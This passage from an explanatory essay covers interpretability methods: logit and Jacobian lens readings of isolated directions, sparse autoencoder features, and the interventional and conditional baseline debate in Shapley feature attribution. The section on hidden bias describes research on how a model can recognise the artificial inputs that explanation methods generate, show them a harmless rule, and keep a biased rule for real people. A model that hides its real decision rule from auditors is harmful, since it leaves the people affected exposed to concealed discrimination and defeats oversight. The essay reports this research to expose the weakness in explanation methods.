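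Normalization also removes a vector's original length. It rescales both $v$ and $10v$ to length $\sqrt d$, as if they were whole activations, so they get the same isolated reading. The probabilities in that reading therefore don't indicate how strongly the direction affects the model. Extremely short vectors are an exception. *Backward Lens* (2024), which applies the logit lens to gradients, reports that near-zero vectors decode to much the same tokens as the zero vector. A likely reason is that implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Rescaling the gradients beforehand gave more recognisable tokens.

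Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, acknowledge that normalizing an SAE feature's decoder direction on its own is an approximation. To see whether it matters, they calculated the features' effects on attention in Gemma-2-9B with and without normalization. The two rankings of features had average correlations between 0.876 and 0.985, depending on the layer. These correlations suggest that the direction's length has little effect on the ranking, but both versions used isolated directions, so neither includes the term $(\hat h\cdot v)(w_t\cdot\hat h)$, which requires a real activation.

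### A missed concept and an invented one

The logit lens distorts a direction's contribution only mildly. A reader with thresholds can get it completely wrong. Return to the example with activations near (8, 0), a standard deviation of 1 on the first axis and the concept direction (0, 1). Suppose the concept is cats and the reader has two units:

- The "cat" unit outputs the second coordinate if the first is above 5, and otherwise outputs 0.
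- The "blank" unit outputs 1 if the first coordinate is below 1, and otherwise outputs 0.

| Input | "Cat" unit | "Blank" unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activation without the concept, (8, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary activation with the concept, (8, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| Concept direction alone, (0, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| The same direction rescaled, (0, 8) | 0 | 1 |
| Zero vector, (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

In context, the reader detects cats correctly. Given the direction alone, it outputs "blank" instead. It almost never does this for a real input, because the first coordinate would have to be seven standard deviations below its mean. Rescaling the direction doesn't help, because its first coordinate stays 0.

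The last row shows that the "blank" reading has nothing to do with the direction. Subtracting the reading of the zero vector would remove it. Mayne and colleagues' zero-vector test similarly exposed a feature that was active because of its bias. The subtraction wouldn't recover the missed concept, and it wouldn't catch every invention. For example, a unit that requires both a first coordinate below 1 and a second coordinate above 2 is inactive for the zero vector and for real inputs, but active for (0, 3).

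Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a similar case using a circuit of three ReLU units, which output 0 whenever their total input is negative. The circuit assigns an input to class A rather than class B when the sum of the units' outputs is positive. Adding the mean difference between the classes to one of the class B inputs changes the decision to A, as expected, but the change comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on every natural input of either class.

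We can extend their arithmetic to the mean difference alone, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The two units that identify class A on natural inputs are both inactive. The third unit outputs 1.5, three times the highest sum for any natural class A input. The isolated reading is correctly "A", but the units that produce it play no part in how the circuit recognises class A.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often real language models behave like this. They took interventions that successfully changed a model's answer, for instance from "he" to "she", and reran each one while holding later neurons to the range those neurons have on natural inputs that give the same answer. If the success depended on unusual activity, this should remove much of it. For standard interventions in four unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on such activity. But for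 an optimised method that had to avoid the model's most obvious directions, the figure was about 30% on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B.

The low rate is only partly reassuring. When Liu and Chen tested their method on hidden pathways they had planted in the models, it detected 80–94% of the successes that relied on pushing single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those where each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. The rate could also be much higher for isolated directions, since standard interventions either add to a real activation or replace it with another real one.

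Liu and Chen's planted pathways also give direct evidence that distance is a poor guide to error. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than chance at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway, because the activations in those successes tended to be closer to natural ones than the activations in genuine successes were.

### What the weights reveal about SAE features

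Multiplying a direction by the unembedding matrix requires no text, so researchers can do it for every feature in an SAE. Liu and Deng did this across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a reading as coherent if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. One coherent list included "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

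On average across layers, 24.0% of features in the smaller Gemma model had coherent readings, compared with 25.6% in the larger one and 20.8% in Llama. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median values for one layer of each model. Looser cutoffs raise the share for Gemma to about 50%, and stricter ones lower the share for Llama to 7%. The pattern across layers depends less on them. In Llama, the share climbs from almost zero in the first layers to over half in the last, while in both Gemma models it is high in the early and late layers and lower in the middle.

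A language model that judged the token lists mostly agreed with this classification. That confirms that the lists are coherent, but not that they describe what the features do. The test was also fairly easy, because the sample contained only features that met all three criteria or none.

The better evidence comes from removing features from real activations. For each of 16 layers, Liu and Deng took up to 100 features with coherent readings and removed each one where it was most active. The score of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing an incoherent feature of similar size at the same position changed that token's score by at most 0.13. This baseline is weak because there was no reason to expect the incoherent feature to affect that token. Still, the top token was read from the weights alone, and removing the feature in context did change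 that token's score. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) finds that removing a feature tied to one token lowers that token's score, as expected, in six language models.

### Features that track inputs and features that drive outputs

A coherent list of tokens can describe the inputs that activate a feature or the outputs it promotes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored each feature on both, using the top 20 logit-lens tokens of its decoder direction. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the *output score*, they amplified the feature while the model continued the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much this promoted the listed tokens.

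They calculated both scores for 100 features in each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and in the middle both were low. Only a few features scored high on both.

At layer 8, one feature's list consists of variants of "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is practically zero. Amplifying it strongly makes the model write "school school school" rather than "primary", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A feature at layer 22 has a similar list of variants of "hair", but its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.81. Amplifying it moderately makes the model write about a girl in a crowd with "her hair a mess". In both cases, the list read in isolation contains a relevant word, but it doesn't show whether the feature records that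 word as the current token or makes the model more likely to write it next.

The "primary" reading may also depend on Gemma's use of the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. A direction that marks the current token as "primary" will therefore tend to give "primary" a high output score. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate matrices, Liu and Deng found almost no coherent output readings in the early layers. When they compared the input embeddings with each feature's *encoder* vector, which determines when the feature is active, they found coherent readings for many early features. Reading only the decoder direction would miss these.

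*From Input to Output* (2026) likewise finds that, in the middle layers, neither the inputs that activate a feature nor the feature's projection onto the vocabulary reliably describes its effect on the output. The paper's output score therefore uses the changes in token probabilities when the feature is amplified in a running model.

### What an exact reading leaves out

Ignoring normalization, $Wv$ is exactly what $v$ contributes to the scores if nothing happens between its layer and the output. But later layers do respond to it. Each layer $k$ adds some vector $F_k(h_k)$ to the residual stream, so adding $v$ at layer $\ell$ changes the final activation by

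$$v + \sum_{k \ge \ell}\bigl[F_k(h_k + \delta_k) - F_k(h_k)\bigr]$$

where $\delta_k$ is the change that has reached layer $k$. The logit lens keeps $v$ and drops the sum. The functions $F_k$ are nonlinear, so the sum depends on the context even when the direct contribution does not. The fewer layers remain, the less there is to drop, which fits the rise in coherent readings toward the end of Llama.

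Some of the effects that the lens leaves out pass through attention, the mechanism that moves information between token positions. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the next layer's attention weights and found features that strongly influence which positions particular attention heads attend to. Removing such a feature from a real activation typically changed the head's attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a matched feature. A feature like this would have a specific function even if its list of tokens were gibberish.

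Through attention, a direction can also affect predictions at later positions, which a list of next-token candidates doesn't cover. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) removed features from layer 15 of a Gemma 2 model and compared the delayed effects with the immediate ones. Of 16,384 features, 14,565 (89%) had a substantial effect on at least one generated token. This is far more than the share with coherent token readings in Liu and Deng's Gemma models, although the criteria are not comparable.

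The Jacobian lens includes the later layers, but only through their average effect $J_\ell$. The lens is linear apart from the final normalization, so isolating $v$ loses nothing relative to that average. However, the average can hide a direction's effect in a particular context. If a direction raises a token's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, the lens assigns the direction a contribution of zero to that score.

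An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows how much the effect of adding a direction can depend on context. The researchers added the Jacobian lens's "lightning" direction to Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout a user's message about implanted thoughts. The model didn't write "lightning" until the point in its reply where it had to say which thought it had detected.

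To measure how much of a concept vector a token reading can cover, the same study approximated each vector with a combination of 16 token directions from the Jacobian lens. This typically captured only 6–7% of the vector's variance. When the researchers used that part to swap one concept for another, the new word was among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the rest of the vector. A token reading can therefore be right about which words a direction makes the model output and still leave out most of the vector, including whatever the model uses for purposes other than naming the concept.

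## Should features be explained with inputs outside the data?

To measure what one part of an input contributes to a model's output, we have to run the model with other parts missing and put something in their place. This problem arises when we isolate a direction, and also when we ask how much an applicant's age contributed to a model's rejection of a loan application. *Feature attribution* is the field that tries to answer questions like the one about age. Here a *feature* means one input to a predictive model, like age or blood pressure, rather than a direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

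Researchers disagree about what should replace the missing features. Suppose a medical model takes a patient's sex and pregnancy status as inputs. To find out how much pregnancy matters, we could give each patient the pregnancy status of another patient chosen at random. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that men would then be marked pregnant as often as women. If we instead allow only combinations that occur, learning that a patient is pregnant also tells us that she is a woman, so the effect of pregnancy gets mixed up with the effect of sex.

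### The Shapley value

Much of the argument concerns the *Shapley value*, a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Let $N$ be a set of $n$ players and $v(S)$ the amount that a subset $S$ of them would earn without the others. Player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

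The bracket is what player $i$ adds by joining the subset $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So if the players join one at a time in a random order, the Shapley value of player $i$ is the average amount $i$ adds by joining.

Shapley proved that only his rule has all four properties that *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) illustrates with salaries. The salaries add up to the company's profit. Equally productive employees earn the same, and an employee who contributes nothing earns nothing. Someone who works for two companies earns the sum of what each would pay separately.

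In feature attribution, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Laberge and Pequignot give the example of a model that outputs 1 if both of its inputs are positive, and 0 otherwise. To explain why it outputs 1 for (1, 1) but 0 for (−1, −1), we change the inputs from −1 to 1 one at a time. The first change adds nothing and the second adds 1. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets ½. This calculation uses the model's outputs for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whether or not such inputs ever occur in the data.

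### Two ways to fill in missing features

A model can't run on part of an input, so $v(S)$ needs a definition. Write $x_S$ for the features we keep and $\bar S$ for the ones that are missing. An *interventional baseline* draws the missing features from the data without regard to the ones we keep:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The missing features come from the same real case, so they fit together with one another, though perhaps not with $x_S$. A *conditional baseline* averages the model's output over the real cases that have the values we keep:

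$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The two definitions are equal if the features are independent of one another, and in general they differ otherwise.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, the most popular software for this purpose, in 2017. They defined its values with the conditional baseline, but because that was hard to compute, they approximated it with the interventional one by assuming that the features were independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, tried to improve the approximation. Later that year, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation was already the right quantity and that such improvements made SHAP worse.

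### Two functions that agree on all real data

A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose there are two features that are always equal, so that the only real inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), each with probability ½. We want to explain the output for (1, 1) for two functions:

$$f(x) = x_1, \qquad g(x) = x_1 + 10\,(x_1 - x_2) = 11x_1 - 10x_2$$

On real data $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, so $f$ and $g$ always give the same output. Both output 1 for (1, 1) and 0.5 on average, so the difference to divide between the two features is 0.5.

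Take $g$ with the interventional baseline. If we keep $x_1 = 1$ and draw $x_2$ at random, $g$ outputs 11 half of the time and 1 the other half, so $v(\{1\}) = 6$. If we keep $x_2 = 1$ and draw $x_1$, it outputs −10 or 1, so $v(\{2\}) = -4.5$. With two features there are only two orders, and each counts for half:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr] = \tfrac12(6 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 + 4.5) = 5.5$$

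The other feature gets $\phi_2 = \tfrac12(-4.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 6) = -5$. With the conditional baseline, the value of either feature determines that the input is (1, 1), so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 1$ for both functions.

| | $f$, interventional | $g$, interventional | $f$ or $g$, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v(\varnothing)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v(\{1\})$ | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| $v(\{2\})$ | 0.5 | −4.5 | 1 |
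| $v(\{1,2\})$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Value of feature 1** | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| **Value of feature 2** | 0 | −5 | 0.25 |

The interventional values follow the formula of each function. For a linear function, each value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which for $g$ gives 11 × 0.5 and −10 × 0.5. The values correctly show that $f$ ignores feature 2. They also show that $g$ would produce outputs far outside its usual range if the two features ever differed, for example because a faulty sensor reported 0 for $x_2$. But 5.5 and −5 are strange numbers for explaining a function that has only output 0 or 1 on real data.

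The conditional values are the same for $f$ and $g$, and they give feature 2 half of the credit for $f$, even though $f$ doesn't use it. They do show that either feature alone is enough to predict the output.

We can replace the 10 with any number $c$ and the function will still agree with $f$ on all real data. The interventional values are then $(1+c)/2$ and $-c/2$. These can be any two numbers that add up to 0.5, and no amount of data can determine which. With $c = -1$ the function is just $x_2$, and feature 2 gets all of the credit. In practice the learning algorithm determines $c$. An algorithm that penalises the squares of the coefficients would choose $c = -0.5$, making both interventional values 0.25, the same as the conditional ones.

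Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) give the general version in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If $n$ features depend on only $d$ underlying quantities, the data satisfy $n - d$ equations like $x_1 - x_2 = 0$. Adding the left-hand side of any such equation to any model input changes the model's formula but not its outputs on real data. Each addition can change the interventional values but cannot change the conditional values.

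### Should an ignored feature get credit?

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional baseline from the difference between observing a value and setting it. If we observe that $x_2 = 1$, we learn that $x_1 = 1$ too. If we set $x_2$ to 1 by hand, $x_1$ stays as it was. Explaining a model means asking what its inputs do to its output, which is a question about setting them. In the notation of Judea Pearl, who developed the standard mathematical treatment of causes, "do" marks a value that somebody has set:

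$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the interventional baseline. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Each number is a separate cause of the output $Y$, and we can change the one for age without changing the one for blood pressure, even if the real characteristics affect each other. The equation therefore requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world.

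The function $f = x_1$ is their example, and they consider it a serious failure that feature 2 gets credit under the conditional baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same thing in practice. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional values of the other seven were not zero.

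This is consistent with Shapley's theorem, which guarantees that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that the guarantee covers features that don't affect $v$, which can exclude features that the model ignores. Under a conditional baseline, an ignored feature can still change $v$ because it carries information about features that the model uses.

Supporters of the conditional baseline don't regard this as a mistake. Aas and colleagues want $v(S)$ to resemble the model's output when we know only the features in $S$, and the conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. On this view, feature 2 deserves credit because someone who knew only that feature could predict the output perfectly. Frye and colleagues similarly describe conditional values as measuring the model's dependence on the information in a feature. The two sides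 use the word "importance" for different quantities.

Sundararajan and Najmi raise another objection that is harder to explain as a difference in definitions. The conditional baseline requires real cases that share the values we keep, and with continuous features there may be no other such cases. If each of a patient's values is unique in the dataset, keeping any one of them leaves only that patient. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature equal credit, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data would have this effect, even for features as different as sex and body mass index.

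Researchers usually estimate the conditional average from similar cases rather than identical ones, so they have to decide how similar the cases must be. Aas and colleagues proposed several methods. One assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, and another gives each case in the data a weight that falls with its Mahalanobis distance from the case they want to explain. The weighting method worked well only when they conditioned on about three features or fewer, so they combined it with the normal distribution for larger sets.

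Frye and colleagues instead trained a second neural network to predict the model's output from an incomplete input. They tested it on a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features, which had enough identical cases to calculate the conditional averages directly. The network's mean squared error was 0.0441, close to the minimum possible of 0.0436, while interventional averages had an error of 0.0634. This is good evidence that the method works on small problems. For larger ones, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that the second network is even harder to train than the model it is supposed to explain.

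The experiments in the 2019 papers did little to settle the dispute, because they tested how accurately a method estimates its target and could not show which target is right. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the correct value of a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. The interventional baseline came much closer to this value than the conditional one did. But for a linear function that value is the interventional value, so the experiment could hardly have turned out differently. Aas and colleagues simulated data with three or ten features and took the exact conditional values as the truth. SHAP's approximation did well when the features were independent but was less accurate than the new methods when they were correlated.

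### Models on inputs they were not trained on

The main case against the interventional baseline is that it depends on how a model behaves where nothing has taught it how to behave. Hooker and Mentch studied this with *permutation importance*, an older method that scores a feature for a whole dataset rather than for one prediction. It shuffles the feature's values among the cases and measures how much the model's error grows:

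$$\text{VI}_j = \sum_{i}\Bigl[L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\bigr) - L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $L$ is the error on one case, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is case $i$ with a shuffled value for feature $j$. Shuffling creates the same kind of mixed-up inputs as the interventional baseline. In the two-function example, suppose the target is $x_1$ and $L$ is the squared error. Shuffling feature 2 changes its value half the time, which has no effect on $f$ but adds 50 to the average error of $g$.

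In one simulation, Hooker and Mentch made the target equal to $x_1$ plus a little noise. A second feature was strongly correlated with $x_1$ but had no effect on the target. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 such cases. Near the data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, the predictions depended on both, because a tree predicts there using an average from whichever part of the data its splits group with that corner. Shuffling a feature's values moves many cases into these corners, so the irrelevant feature appears to matter.

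Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on the same kind of data and found that their predictions disagreed much more on inputs away from the training data than on inputs near it. This suggests checking any interventional explanation by computing it for several equally accurate models. If the values are very different, they depend on something the data don't determine.

A larger simulation had ten features, two of them correlated. Forests and networks ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same true effect, and often above one with an effect 20% larger. Linear models got the order right because the true relationship was linear and they extrapolated it correctly. Correlated features therefore make permutation importance misleading only if the model is also flexible enough to go wrong outside the data.

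The scores accurately describe the forests, whose predictions do depend on the irrelevant feature in the empty corners. They are wrong only as descriptions of the process that generated the data. However, the scores may mostly reflect how the forests behave on inputs they will never receive.

Hooker and Mentch recommend shuffling a feature only among values that fit the other features, or retraining the model without it. They argue in the title of a later version, written with Zhou, that variable importance "Requires at least One More Model". Retraining can make two near-duplicate features both look unimportant, because the new model can replace either with the other. To detect this, Hooker and Mentch suggest removing pairs of features together.

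Frye and colleagues tested explanations of single predictions on generated data. In an ordinary case, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the outliers, which made up 1% of cases, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers with perfect accuracy. They reasoned that a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest values to those five features. The interventional values failed this test for a quarter of outliers with very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional values failed far less often.

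It is debatable whether the way the data arose also correctly describes what the detector computes. Frye and colleagues offer more convincing evidence from the detector's outputs during the calculation. Combining features from a case where the hidden value is 0 with features from a case where it is 1 produces an input that looks like an outlier, so the interventional baseline was comparing the outlier with artificial outliers that the method itself had created.

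### Hidden bias

If explanations depend on inputs that never occur, someone who controls the model's behaviour on those inputs can control the explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that this works against SHAP and another popular method. They started with models that decided about people solely on the basis of a sensitive characteristic such as race. They then trained a classifier to distinguish real inputs from the artificial ones that explanation methods create, and used it to switch between two rules:

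$$e(x) = \begin{cases} \text{biased rule}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \text{harmless rule}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model always applies the biased rule to real people, but the explanation comes mostly from the harmless one. Taufiq and colleagues summarise the result as giving the sensitive characteristic no credit. Conditional values computed exactly would avoid this problem because they would never use the harmless rule.

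Such a trick is unnecessary if another feature can stand in for the sensitive one. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty on how much its output changed when they switched only the person's recorded sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. Its interventional value for sex was zero, while its conditional value was similar to the original network's.

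The zero is unsurprising, because the penalty was on almost exactly what the interventional value measures. The predictions had to change very little, which is more interesting. Frye and colleagues conclude that the two networks have the same gender bias and that the interventional explanation hides it. Sundararajan and Najmi draw the opposite conclusion about much the same situation. If a model must not use sex and doesn't, a conditional explanation would wrongly suggest that it had broken the rule.

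Both are right, but about different rules. If the law forbids using a person's recorded sex, the interventional value is the right one to check. If it forbids decisions that correlate with sex, even through other features, an interventional value of zero doesn't show that the model complies. Slack's models are a clearer case against the interventional baseline, because they use race for every real person and the explanation still doesn't show it.

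### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) generalised this observation, arguing that the right baseline depends on the application. An applicant who wants to improve a credit score needs to know how the model would respond to a change, so the explanation should be true to the model, which favours the interventional baseline. A biologist who trains a model to find genes related to a disease cares more about the genes than about the model. If two genes carry the same information and the model uses only one, the biologist would still want to know about both, so the explanation should be true to the data, which favours the conditional baseline.

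Frye and colleagues provide the best evidence that conditional values are true to the data. Suppose a model is perfect, so that its output is the real probability $p(y \mid x)$ of the label $y$. Then

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = p(y \mid x_S)$$

and the model has disappeared from the formula. To test this on an imperfect model, they went back to the drug survey and trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the ten features. They calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed closely with the conditional values of a single forest that had all ten features. This is useful to someone who wants to know which features are predictive. For someone who wants to know how a particular model works, it is a reason for concern, because every perfect model would get the same explanation.

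The division is also less clear-cut than the slogan suggests. An explanation that is true to the model helps a credit applicant only if the change it describes could happen. Advice based on the model's response to a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment would be true to the model but useless to the applicant.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) rejects both baselines for general use. The interventional baseline relies on impossible inputs, and the conditional baseline gives results that depend on which redundant features are included. Suppose we add a third copy of the feature to the two-function example. The model $f = x_1$ still uses only feature 1, but under the conditional baseline all three features now get $0.5/3 \approx 0.17$. Feature 1 has lost a third of its credit, although the model is the same and the new copy adds no information.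 The paper also finds that Shapley values poorly match what people expect from an explanation, and recommends them only for narrow uses where they have a clear interpretation.

### Removing words from a text

With language models, the features are often the words or tokens of the input, and removing some of them usually leaves text that nobody would write. Many methods for explaining text classifiers score a word by how much the classifier's confidence drops without it. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object that a classifier not trained on incomplete text responds to it in ways that partly reflect its random initial weights. This misleads people, who naturally take the explanation to be about what the classifier has learned.

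Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words, and some produced inputs that were more unusual for the classifier than others. Their main remedy was to train the classifier on incomplete texts as well, so that such inputs are no longer unusual. This deals with the objection directly and, unlike the conditional baseline, doesn't require modeling which words go together. But it produces a different classifier, and someone who needs to explain a model already in use can't be sure that the retrained version works the same way.

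### Attempts at a compromise

Taufiq and colleagues accept Janzing's argument that explaining a model means setting its inputs, but they also want to ignore the model's behaviour outside the data. Their method, ManifoldShap, makes up inputs as the interventional baseline does and then discards the unrealistic ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr]$$

$\mathcal{Z}$ is the region where we trust the model. In practice, a classifier trained to recognise unrealistic inputs can define this region. Changes to the model outside $\mathcal{Z}$ cannot affect the explanation, so the attack by Slack and colleagues fails as long as the classifier is accurate. Taufiq and colleagues also report that their values are much less sensitive than conditional values to correlations between the features.

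In the two-function example, if $\mathcal{Z}$ contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), then keeping either feature at 1 leaves only (1, 1), and ManifoldShap gives each feature 0.25 for both functions. When one feature completely determines another, ManifoldShap gives the same result as the conditional baseline and credits a feature that the model doesn't use.

ManifoldShap can do better when the features don't always match. Suppose they differ in one case out of ten, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a probability of 5%. For $f = x_1$, the conditional values are 0.3 and 0.2. If $\mathcal{Z}$ includes the two rare combinations, ManifoldShap gives 0.5 and 0, which correctly shows that $f$ ignores feature 2. If the classifier rejects them as unrealistic, the values go back to 0.25 and 0.25. So the result can depend entirely on how rare a combination has to be before we stop trusting the model, and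 the method doesn't set that threshold.

Yeh and colleagues had proposed multiplying the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unlikely inputs count for little. Taufiq and colleagues show that this method can assign a value of zero to the only feature the model uses. In their example, the two features are independent and standard normal, and the model is $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$ and leaves a function of $x_2$ alone, so feature 1 gets a value of zero.

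A simpler approach is to compare the input with a more suitable group. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) explains a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. When the comparison group was the general population, his age and sex mattered most. When it was other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more, because he was more active than most men his age. Chen and colleagues suggest that a narrower group could also produce fewer unrealistic combinations, since its members already resemble the person. They didn't test this, and features can also be strongly correlated within a narrow group.

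The narrowest choice is a single reference input. Sundararajan and Najmi favour this and prove that, with one fixed reference, the Shapley value is again the only method with a set of reasonable properties. They admit that using a single reference can create very unrealistic inputs, such as photographs with some pixels blacked out. Chen and colleagues found that with a black reference image, black pixels in the photograph also get almost no credit, even when they are clearly part of the object, because replacing black with black changes nothing.

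### The debate in 2026

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a July 2026 survey of research up to the end of 2024, Sarpong and Commey treat the dispute as one that neither side can win. They conclude, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They say the choice of $v$ is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based methods. They think that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which properties one wants an explanation to have. They propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers at least report their choices.

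The survey cites two results in support. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so the choice of method makes a practical difference. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no attribution method can have all of a small set of desirable properties.

Others still consider it an error to use inputs outside the data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, call methods that shuffle features freely "flawed due to extrapolation errors" and offer three replacements that reduce or eliminate extrapolation. Hooker and Mentch's simulations support their view when the question is about the data. But if the question is about the model, a checklist and a ban both miss the difference between $f$ and $g$.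 Finding out that $g$ would output 11 if a sensor failed requires trying an input that isn't in the data.

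## Do the attribution arguments apply to directions inside a model?

A direction is one part of an activation, much as age is one part of a loan application. To measure its contribution, we have to replace the other parts with something, so we again have to choose between baselines. This comparison is an inference, since the attribution papers discuss a model's inputs and not directions inside it.

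### Baselines for a direction

Let $g$ be a reader, $\hat v$ a direction of length 1, and $a(h) = \hat v\cdot h$ the amount of the direction in an activation $h$. Suppose we want to read an amount $a$. We can give the reader the direction alone, put the amount $a$ into activations chosen at random, or average over the activations that already contain it:

$$g_{\text{alone}} = g(a\hat v), \qquad g_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[g\bigl(h + (a - a(h))\,\hat v\bigr)\bigr], \qquad g_{\text{cond}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[g(h)\mid a(h) = a\bigr]$$

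Labelling an SAE feature from the texts that activate it is a rough version of the conditional baseline. Reading a direction alone is closer to the interventional baseline, because it ignores what usually occurs with the direction, but it is more extreme. An interventional baseline takes the missing parts from a real case, so they are at least consistent with one another. An isolated direction has zeros everywhere else, which amounts to using the zero vector as a single fixed reference, and in many models the zero vector is far from the mean activation.

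Extending the earlier toy reader shows the difference. Its activations are near 8 on the first axis. Its "cat" unit outputs the second coordinate if the first is above 5, and its "blank" unit outputs 1 if the first is below 1. We now add a third axis for dogs, with a "dog" unit that works like the "cat" unit. The cat and dog coordinates are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and their correlation is ⅔ because texts about cats often mention dogs. Activations with 3 on the cat axis therefore average 2 on the dog axis.

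| How we read 3 units of the cat direction | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Blank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Interventional baseline | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional baseline | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The interventional reading correctly describes how the reader responds to the cat direction in context. The conditional reading also includes dogs, although the direction has no dog component, just as the conditional baseline gave credit to a feature that the model ignored. A label based on a feature's top texts can be wrong for the same reason, naming a concept that often appears alongside the correct one. The isolated reading misses cats. It depends on an unusual input, a common objection to interventional baselines, and it also describes the reader's ordinary behaviour incorrectly.

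### The reader is a second function

Janzing and colleagues defended the interventional baseline by arguing that explaining a function means setting its inputs and observing its output. On this view, even a strange output is a fact about the function we want to explain. The model's later layers turn an activation into a prediction, but a readout adds a second function, the reader, which turns the activation into words. Researchers usually want to explain the model rather than the reader.

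The defence applies when the model's own later layers read the isolated direction, because any strange response is still the model's response. It applies only partly to the logit lens, which uses the model's last step but skips the layers in between. For a trained verbalizer, the defence can establish at most that the reading accurately describes how the verbalizer responds to the direction, not how the model does.

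The two functions that agreed on all real data have a close parallel here. Take a function $s(h)$ that is 0 for every activation the model produces and 1 for the isolated direction, and add a multiple of it to one of the verbalizer's token scores:

$$g'(h) = g(h) + c\,s(h)$$
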